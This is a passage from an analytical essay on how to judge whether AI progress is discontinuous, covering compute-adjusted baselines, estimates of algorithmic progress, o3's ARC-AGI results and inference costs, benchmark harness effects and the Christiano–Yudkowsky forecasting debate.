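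The total also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It interprets reported projections as showing that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. It is also unclear whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated some of its training data. Counting more of these inputs would move GPT-5 back towards the line.

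### Does a jump in spending explain the jump away?

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was about ten times the size of the largest language model before it, and OpenAI built it after finding that loss fell predictably with scale. On one view, GPT-3 was a clear case of continuous progress, because OpenAI spent more on scale and got roughly the improvement it expected. Any discontinuity, on this view, was in the investment. The opposing view is that only the size of the improvement and the time it took should count, because a government has the same few months to prepare for a new capability whether it came from more spending or a new method.

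A good practical argument for the first view is that budgets limit spending. Large jumps in investment are easiest where earlier spending was low, as it was for Go programs before DeepMind and for post-training before 2024, and much harder for the leading projects in an expensive field. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so a 25-fold jump from there would cost about $12.5 billion at constant prices. A project that size needs chips, buildings and electricity, and outsiders can often see these being put in place, whereas a better training method can appear without any of those signs.

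But spending jumps aren't rare or harmless just because they are foreseeable. The steamship Great Eastern existed largely because one engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, decided to build on an unprecedented scale. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* treats the ship as possible evidence that a single person, exploring or ignoring economic incentives, can cause a sizeable discontinuity. Its size required a lot of iron, but it would be odd to remove it from a list of sudden changes for that reason.

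An analyst can also adjust for too much. Brundage wanted to allow for data and effort as well as hardware, since AlphaGo had a large collection of recorded games and a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than other Go projects. Each adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to judge how good DeepMind's ideas were, but an analyst who subtracts every input that contributed to a result will eventually have no jump left.

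Comparing the gain with the added training compute helps predict how the capability will spread, even when the timing of the gain already shows how much warning there was. If a developer got a 25-fold gain purely by spending more on compute, a rival needs a similar budget to match it. If the gain came from a better training method, a rival that learns the method can match the new model with a twenty-fifth of the compute the old method would have needed. A gain from a better method probably spreads much faster, and limits on access to chips would do less to contain it.

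### How much do recipes normally improve?

Training recipes improve every year, so some compute-equivalent gain above 1 is normal, but the baseline so far treats any such gain as unexpected. Researchers often combine compute growth and recipe improvement into "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated improvement in efficiency. A model is then discontinuous only if its capabilities exceed what the trend in effective compute predicts. Testing this requires an estimate of how fast recipes usually improve.

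Estimates of how much the compute needed for a given performance falls each year range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats each year's better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training data, and its central estimate is about 3-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate 6-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers better data as well as better algorithms, reviews the literature and estimates 10-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts 20-fold for the following year.

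| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, forecast | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a lower figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed about 4-fold a year in 2025.

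This spread is wide enough to reverse the verdicts in the earlier example. The next table shows the 25-fold gain divided by the gain expected from added compute and a year of better recipes combined. A result above 1 means the model did better than expected. The three rates are the low end, best guess and high end of Epoch AI's range.

| Actual rise in compute | Recipes improve 2-fold | 10-fold | 50-fold |
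|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5-fold | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| None | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A 25-fold gain without any extra compute is far above trend if training recipes usually improve 2-fold a year, but below trend if they usually improve 50-fold. Recipe improvement also affects whether the gain was large for the time elapsed, because the earlier table assumed that compute explained all past progress. If compute grows 5-fold a year and recipes improve 10-fold, a normal year brings a 50-fold gain, and the new model is slightly behind schedule.

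Some of the disagreement comes from thin data. One common method picks a capability level and tracks the smallest training run that reaches it over time. Epoch AI shows how badly this can go wrong with the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

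How much of a gain seems to come from better algorithms also depends on the capability level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, early models might need an absurd amount of compute, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all of the gain.

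MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI notes that this reduces the compute needed for known capabilities without necessarily giving access to new ones. Catch-up rates are therefore probably too high to use as the normal rate for a new frontier model.

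The comparison is also difficult because the benefit of a better algorithm can depend on how much compute it runs on. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models using two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer, which replaced it after 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest performance target and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. The gap kept widening with scale, and most of the other improvements they tested made little difference at any scale.

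Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 compute levels and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from developers using a few old inventions with ever more compute. Efficiency appears to grow exponentially when measured against an LSTM, but may hardly grow at all when measured against a Transformer from the same period.

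If a developer suddenly uses 25 times the compute, its efficiency relative to an old design could rise without any new ideas, and an analyst could mistake that for a breakthrough. Comparing the model with a scaling line for its immediate predecessor's recipe avoids most of this problem. The evidence for this effect is limited, because the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, the results extrapolate the trends by around five orders of magnitude in compute.

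### The missing compute figures

All of this requires knowing how much compute a developer used, and outsiders usually don't know this for the leading models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers don't release the model for others to run), including every closed system from 2026.

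The capability data are instead missing for open-weight systems, which anyone can download. All 35 had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 62 systems, 26 had a time horizon, all of them closed, and only seven of those also had a compute estimate. A line fitted through those seven would not show whether compute, better algorithms or longer reasoning had caused the rise in time horizons.

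Costa chose which systems to analyze, so these proportions don't describe all AI models. The missing figures are still a serious problem for the compute baseline, because they are concentrated among the recent closed models that people most want to judge. For example, a compute-adjusted verdict on Claude Mythos Preview has to start from outsiders' guesses about its training compute. If such a guess could be three times too high or too low, an apparent compute-equivalent gain of 5 could be anywhere from 1.7 to 15.

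Sometimes it is enough to know whether training compute rose or fell. For GPT-5, Epoch AI could be fairly confident that compute had fallen without knowing by how much. In other cases the developer would have to help. It could compare a new model with its own earlier scaling line, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss, and publish only the compute-equivalent gain. That ratio would not reveal how much compute the developer had used, but outsiders would have to trust the calculation.

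## How much of o3's ARC-AGI result came from inference compute?

Training compute does not include inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI used an unusually large amount of inference compute in December 2024, when a preview of its o3 model took the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

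ARC-AGI-1 consists of small visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple ideas such as counting and symmetry, so factual knowledge hardly helps.

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for training and holds others back. The main o3 scores come from 100 "semi-private" puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, explains that a semi-private set is unpublished but has passed through AI companies' online services, so it could have leaked. A separate private set avoids that risk.

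### From 56 years ahead to no record at all

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1 | Late 2024 | About 30% (approximate) |
| Combined competition entries | 2024 | 81% (private set) |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% |

The figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is a stand-in. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) puts the maximum score for typical systems that write out a single chain of reasoning at around 30%, and o1 probably scored close to that.

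Scores rose 5 points in the four years from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the 70.7-point gain from GPT-4o to the preview's lower score would have taken about 57 years. It took about seven months, so that score was 56 years ahead of the trend, and the preview's higher score was 65 years ahead.

Including o1, which scored 30%, raises the earlier rate to 30 points in four and a half years, or about 6.7 points a year. o3's lead over the trend then shrinks to about 7 years for its lower score and 9 years for its higher one. If the trend starts at GPT-4o instead of GPT-3, both leads are about a year.

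The lower score isn't a record if competition entries are included. ARC Prize reports that a large ensemble of low-compute programs, purpose-built for ARC and entered in contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, scored 81%. The preview's higher score beat that by 6.5 points, which is less than a year of progress. Exactly how much less depends on when programs that try huge numbers of possible rules reached their best scores of up to 50%, which ARC Prize dates only to "years ago".

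| Earlier systems in the trend | Lead at 75.7% | Lead at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-4o | 56 years | 65 years |
| The same, plus o1 | About 7 years | About 9 years |
| The same, plus competition entries | None | Under a year |

The competition entries are a poor baseline for general-purpose models because teams built them for this one kind of puzzle. The 81% also combines many teams' work and comes from a different set of puzzles. But the 56-year figure is worse, because it treats four years of near-zero scores as a reliable rate of progress. Seven years is the most sensible of these estimates, although it depends heavily on one approximate score for o1.

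### What the two runs cost

At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize tested the o3 preview at two levels of inference compute. It called the lower-compute run "high-efficiency" and the higher-compute run "low-efficiency".

| | 6 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |

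Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. The more expensive run made about 170 times as many attempts, rather than reasoning for longer on each one. Its score was 11.8 points higher, or roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI hasn't explained how the system chose between its attempts, but ARC Prize guessed that another model evaluated them.

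The dollar costs are much less certain than the token counts, because ARC Prize had to estimate them using another model's price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, by the developer and blogger Simon Willison, records the original estimate of $6,677 for a six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, so the estimate assumed a price of about $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimate tenfold. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million. ARC Prize's table still lists $66,772 for the public run, which is apparently the March estimate.

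These revisions change the cost of the 1,024-attempt run from about $342,000 to $3.4 million and then to $456,000, although the number of tokens stayed the same. ARC Prize had said the six-attempt run topped the public leaderboard, which has a $10,000 limit, but at the March price that run would have cost about $20,100. Token counts are therefore better than dollars for measuring how much computation a score required, at least within one model. Dollars are still useful for comparing different models, whose tokens can require very different amounts of computation.

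### What a single score hides

Let S(m, c) be the score of model m when it can use c units of inference compute per puzzle. If GPT-4o has a small budget c₁ and o3 has a large budget c₂, the difference between their scores is

S(o3, c₂) − S(GPT-4o, c₁) = [S(o3, c₁) − S(GPT-4o, c₁)] + [S(o3, c₂) − S(o3, c₁)]

The first bracket is the improvement in the model at the old budget, and the second is the gain from the larger budget. ARC Prize's two runs measure only part of the second bracket, because even the cheaper run produced 335,000 tokens per puzzle. A model that answers directly needs to write little more than the final grid, which has at most 900 squares.

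We could also split the difference by giving GPT-4o the larger budget first:

S(o3, c₂) − S(GPT-4o, c₁) = [S(o3, c₂) − S(GPT-4o, c₂)] + [S(GPT-4o, c₂) − S(GPT-4o, c₁)]

The two splits can give very different answers. Suppose both models would score 5% with the small budget, but only o3 would improve with the large one. The first split then attributes the entire gain to compute, while the second attributes it to the model. Both are correct, because o3's advantage in this case is its ability to use more compute, so no single percentage can describe how much of the gain came from inference compute.

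### Comparing systems at equal cost

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Readers can compare the scores of systems that cost the same, or see how much different systems cost to reach a given score. One model can appear as several connected points, one for each level of reasoning effort.

The table gives the same kind of comparison for the preview and the models OpenAI released in April 2025. The costs for the April models come from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, so they may overstate what it would cost to run those models on ARC-AGI-1.

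| System and reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 21% | $0.05 |
| o4-mini, medium | 42% | $0.23 |
| o3 as released, low | 41% | $1.22 |
| o3 as released, medium | 53% | $2.52 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The smaller o4-mini matched the released o3's 41% for about a fifth of the cost, so a chart of scores alone would miss its main advantage. Each extra point costs much more higher up the table. Going from $2.52 to $27 adds 23 points, though with a different model, while going from $27 to $4,560 adds only 12. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task, less than the preview cost in either run.

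This comparison doesn't include GPT-4o, which scored 5% on a much smaller budget. A fair test at $27 per puzzle would let GPT-4o make many attempts and use some method of choosing between them. It might well have scored higher that way, because brute-force programs with no language model had solved up to half of these puzzles.

### Training on the puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set. This was legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes those puzzles so that systems can learn the format and the basic ideas, and the test puzzles were different. But it makes the comparison with earlier general-purpose models less fair, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training when the results came out.

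The preview scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, with six attempts at each puzzle. Such a gap can mean that a developer has fitted its model to public material, but this one could easily be due to chance or a difference in difficulty. The semi-private score comes from only 100 puzzles, which gives it a standard error of about 4 points.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower, at 41% with low effort and 53% with medium. ARC Prize lists several differences that could explain the drop. OpenAI said that the released o3 was a different model with less inference compute available, and that the company hadn't trained it directly on ARC. The company had also tuned it for chat and other products. We can't tell how much each difference contributed.

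The medium score is also a slight underestimate, because the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked the rest wrong. At high effort it answered just 37 and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that score off the leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier.

Even so, the released o3 scored 53%, which was about 37 years ahead of the trend line from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, or about 3 years ahead if the line includes o1.

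### Did OpenAI buy the result or find a new ability?

The sceptical interpretation is that OpenAI achieved the headline score by taking the reasoning approach it already had in o1, training it on the right kind of puzzle, and paying for up to 1,024 attempts at each question. An ordinary leaderboard doesn't show how much was spent, so a spending increase looks like a leap in ability.

ARC Prize gave nearly the opposite interpretation. It argued that earlier language models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had learned in training, whereas o3 could combine what it knew into a new procedure for an unfamiliar puzzle. It concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". ARC Prize suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, but acknowledged that this was speculation.

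The released o3's low-effort score is good evidence that spending alone doesn't explain o3's ARC-AGI result. At that setting, the model scored 41% for around a dollar per puzzle, without direct training on ARC. That is 36 points above GPT-4o and above the roughly 30% ceiling for typical single-chain reasoning systems.

By a rough estimate, spending beyond about a dollar per puzzle probably explains between a seventh and just over half of the 82.5-point gain from GPT-4o to the preview's best score. The lower bound is the 12 points gained by making 1,024 attempts instead of six. The upper bound is the gap of about 47 points between the preview's best run and the released o3 at low effort, which reflects the ARC training and the different model as well as the larger budget. Some of the remaining 36 points also came from inference compute, since o3 reasons before it answers even at low effort.

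Later prices are another test, because high scores that depended mainly on brute repetition should have stayed expensive until computation became much cheaper. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by July 2026. ARC Prize says its leaderboard lists only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would be $100 per puzzle on a set of 100, but it has exceeded that limit on a newer benchmark. If Opus 5 stayed within the limit, it beat the o3 preview's best score by 10 percentage points for less than a forty-fifth of the cost.

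A fall that large in 19 months is hard to explain with cheaper chips alone. Models had become much better at solving these puzzles without huge numbers of attempts. This fits the view that reasoning training gave models a new ability, which the preview had in an early, inefficient form. It doesn't prove that the preview already had the full ability, because later developers had better methods and more time to train on similar puzzles.

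o3's results on ARC-AGI-2 give reason to doubt how general its new ability was. The released o3 scored below 3%, although the benchmark used the same format as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC Prize designed the puzzles to be easy for people. A model that could work out any unfamiliar rule should have scored much higher. Before the benchmark came out, ARC Prize had predicted that even the preview might score under 30% with high compute. Fifteen months after the released o3's result, Opus 5 scored 90.4%.

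The better-supported claim is therefore that o3 could turn inference compute into correct answers much more efficiently than earlier general-purpose models, not that those models lacked the ability with any amount of inference compute. GPT-4o was bad at these puzzles in ordinary use, scoring 5%, but that score doesn't show how it would have done with thousands of attempts and a good way of checking them.

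### GPT-6 Astra and the harness

The harness can also change a model's score a lot. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games. The AI system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. The best AI score at launch was 0.50%, while people could solve every game.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same set of games.

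The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward written notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses the developer's own method of condensing a long history. ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter result to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

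The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 spent on the 62.7% run. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". With the Standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. Much of the reasoning in the Standard runs may have gone into recovering what Astra had already worked out, so those results alone could overstate how much reasoning it needed to play these games.

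OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history when it got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the change didn't involve a better model or a larger budget.

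A harness can also contain part of the solution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an April 2026 score of 95.3% on the public games, when frontier models were scoring below 1% with the official harness. The entry is described as "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness". A chart that mixed harnesses could place the breakthrough months before Astra.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, would exclude harnesses of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a developer's customers, if the settings and cost are clear. Astra's 99.9% is legitimate by this standard, but it still needs a baseline from a comparable harness.

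TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The matching comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

That is still a very large gain over Sol, but the previous best score was Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, set with the Standard harness in late July. The best score had risen by about 7.4 points a month from the launch in March until then. Astra scored 32.5 points higher about six weeks later. A gain of that size would have taken about 4.4 months at the earlier rate, so Astra was roughly three months ahead of that trend. Comparing its 99.9% with the same trend would put it about eight months ahead.

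The three-month figure is probably too high, because scores were accelerating. On the Standard harness, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. Even these official scores aren't perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt but kept the old scores for the six models already tested, because retesting them would cost about $40,000.

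## Did informed observers expect the change?

The o3 preview was about seven years ahead of a trend line based on three scores, one of them approximate. To find out whether people had warning, we could instead check what informed people had expected. The baseline is then a forecast, meaning the probabilities that a stated group gave, on a recorded date before the event, to the possible answers to a precise question. Surprise is how improbable the actual outcome was under that forecast.

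A forecast should include a range as well as a best guess, to show how wrong the forecasters thought they might be. It should also have been recorded before the change, because people who say afterwards that nobody saw it coming may be misremembering what they thought.

### Four measures of surprise

In the invented series, the best score was 112 at the end of 2024, the trend predicted 116 for 2025, and the new system scored 124. Suppose a panel in December 2024 had given these probabilities for the best score a year later, with a median of 117.

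| Best score at the end of 2025 | Panel's probability |
|---|---|
| 112 to 115 | 30% |
| 116 to 119 | 45% |
| 120 to 123 | 20% |
| 124 or more | 5% |

The simplest measure is the distance between the result and the median forecast, which is 7 points. This doesn't account for how confident the panel was, but the result's position in the panel's forecast distribution does. The result fell in the top 5% of that distribution.

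The negative log probability turns that position into a quantity of surprise:

surprise in bits = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that the forecasters gave to what happened. At 5% the surprise is 4.3 bits, a little more than that of four heads in a row from a fair coin. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A panel with the same median that gave 20% to a score of 124 or more would have been surprised by 2.3 bits, and a panel that gave it 0.1% would have been surprised by 10 bits.

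Analysts have to choose the outcome categories before they see the result, because any outcome is improbable if the categories are narrow enough. If the panel had given a score of exactly 117 a probability of 12%, that score would count as 3.1 bits of surprise, even though it was the panel's median forecast.

The last measure is how many months early the event came, which requires forecasters to have predicted a date. If the panel's median date for the first score of 124 was December 2026, the system was 12 months earlier than the panel expected, though it was two years ahead of the old trend.

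An event can come well before the median forecast date without being very surprising. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 20% chance by 2039. Agreement by then would be at least 11 years earlier than the median date, but only about 2.3 bits of surprise.

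### Expected jumps and unexpected trends

A result can depart from the trend without surprising anyone. Suppose the developer of the invented 2025 system had announced a year ahead that it would use 27 times as much training compute. A panel that knew how compute affected scores would have forecast a score of about 124, although extrapolating the trend in scores over time gave 116.

A result can be on trend and still surprise people, especially if growth is exponential. A metric that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If a panel expected it to double in that year, its forecast would be too low by a factor of four, even though the trend had not changed.

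The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui may have been close to the existing trend in Go programs' strength. In a 2021 conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. (A stone is a unit of handicap in Go, equal to about 230 Elo points by DeepMind's conversion.) This version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from extra computing power.

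AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without records of human games, was much further ahead of schedule. Christiano estimated that it was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. At an earlier rate of roughly 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead. He first reduced the lead to between seven and nine years to allow for better hardware and inflated ratings, then settled on about ten.

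Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly, recalled being more surprised by AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui than by AlphaGo Zero. In the continuation of that discussion by Cotra, Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said AlphaGo Zero surprised him less because AlphaGo had already set a precedent, though he thought AlphaGo Zero might have been the greater achievement.

| | Little surprise | Large surprise |
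|---|---|---|
| **Near the trend** | GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI predicted from smaller models | AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, by Christiano's estimate |
| **Well off the trend** | AlphaGo Zero, after AlphaGo's victories | The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1, about seven years ahead |

Of these four cases, only GPT-4's loss is classified using a forecast made in advance, and that forecast was based on how loss changes with compute, not over time. The other three rely on people's reactions or memories. They show that surprise and deviation from trend don't always occur together, but they don't measure how surprised people were.

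### What a panel expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
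|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

A horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would not have been surprising at the end of 2026, but reaching it in 18 days was. If the horizon had grown at a steady percentage rate from 1.5 hours on 20 April to the 3.4 hours that experts forecast for 31 December, it would have reached 3 hours 6 minutes in early December. By that calculation, the result came almost seven months early.

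But the panel didn't forecast a steady path. A panelist who expected one major release during the year, without knowing when, could have given the same median and not been surprised by a release in May. The survey also stayed open for three days after METR's update, so some panelists may have known the result when they answered. The seven months are therefore only a rough indication that progress was faster than expected. The medians alone also don't give the probability needed to calculate the surprise in bits.

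The experts' two medians also imply very different rates of progress. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR originally found for the 50% horizon. Growth from 3.4 hours to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. The two medians may still be consistent, since they can come from different people and some experts may have expected progress to stall.

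The baseline still depends heavily on which forecast we use. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the May result, it would reach 8 hours around the end of February 2027. That would be on METR's original trend, but about three years before the experts' median date and ten years before the public's.

### Can anyone find a smooth curve afterwards?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running response to Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, and the two then debated it. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange that November (MIRI, 2021). Christiano expected AI to become more useful in fairly small steps, and weaker systems to have large effects before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky thought a system could go from having little effect on the world to transforming it with very little in between.

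In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that people can always find a precursor once they know what happened, but that gradual progress in a technology's components doesn't imply gradual progress in its results. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. AlphaGo, he said, added only a small amount to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance.

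A week later he applied this to Christiano's Go estimates. They measured progress in stones instead of Elo, which made him suspect that somebody had adjusted the metric in hindsight until the past seemed predictable. He also said he couldn't recall the AI field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that it was about to beat top professionals.

Christiano replied that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he used stones only as a convenient unit of Elo. He said that people had made the same arguments about Go before the event. He thought that extending trends had worked extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting, and that Yudkowsky had to say in advance what he expected if he wanted credit for developments that surprised people like Christiano.

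The 2014 graph is good evidence against the charge that Christiano chose the metric afterwards, but weaker evidence against the charge that nobody predicted the result. To turn the graph into a forecast, someone still had to extend the line and judge how much it would bend when a large laboratory took over from small teams. Yudkowsky applied the right test when he asked whether Christiano was on record as expecting AlphaGo to win because it was on trend.

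People can disagree about what a published forecast predicted. In a 1988 book, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano thought Moravec had meant about 2030, which was still a reasonable forecast in 2021. Their readings differed by twenty years because Moravec hadn't specified precisely enough what would count as success.

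### Turning the dispute into bets

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, partly to correct for his own hindsight bias. He kept seeing results that seemed to favour Yudkowsky's view, and more results that seemed to count against it, but he could have been interpreting them to suit his own view.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement that future events would settle. Both believed their views fitted the present world, and both tended to forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. In a later discussion with Cotra, Yudkowsky imagined that if he pointed to a trend that supported him, Christiano would adopt it as his own forecast. Christiano was willing to bet that annual world growth would reach 10% before AI ended the world, but Yudkowsky could not win that bet until the world was ending.

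Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, suggested taking a basket of performance metrics and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. This would have directly tested how often discontinuities happen. Yudkowsky worried about how to define a break and what probabilities to assign, so the bet first required agreement on a criterion for discontinuity. He also expected measurable trends to continue in the short run, partly because developers optimise for benchmarks.

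Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal results in July 2025. According to a comment under the post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

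The AI gold was a surprise of 3.6 bits for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. The difference is one bit because Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability Christiano had, and Christiano had agreed beforehand that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the surprises would have been 0.12 bits for Christiano and 0.25 for Yudkowsky, and Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. He would have needed roughly eight such wins to offset one loss, so a single bet is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

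Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff (an abrupt rise to very powerful AI) from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would provide little evidence about extending trends, because there was almost no trend in Olympiad performance to extend. When past scores can't provide a baseline, forecasts sometimes can.

### Whose forecast, how old and how wide?

A good reason to judge discontinuity by expectations is that people prepare for what they expect. A government that thinks a capability is three years away will probably schedule its tests and laws accordingly. If the capability arrives in six months, the government will be unready, even if the result fits a trend line its advisers never looked at.

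Preparation doesn't depend only on what people think is likely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on their probabilities. A government could give an event a 5% chance and still have a plan ready. So although surprise is evidence of poor preparation, the preparations actually in place are better evidence of how ready people were.

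Recorded forecasts also fix the baseline before anyone knows the result. Statistical tests can partly correct for analysts choosing a curve afterwards, but a dated forecast with clear rules for settling it avoids that problem. Analysts can still choose which forecast to use, and that choice can change the verdict.

How surprising the Olympiad gold was depends on whose forecast we use. A commenter under Christiano's post put the chance at 30%, and another commenter had just pushed a play-money prediction market down from 58% to 40%.

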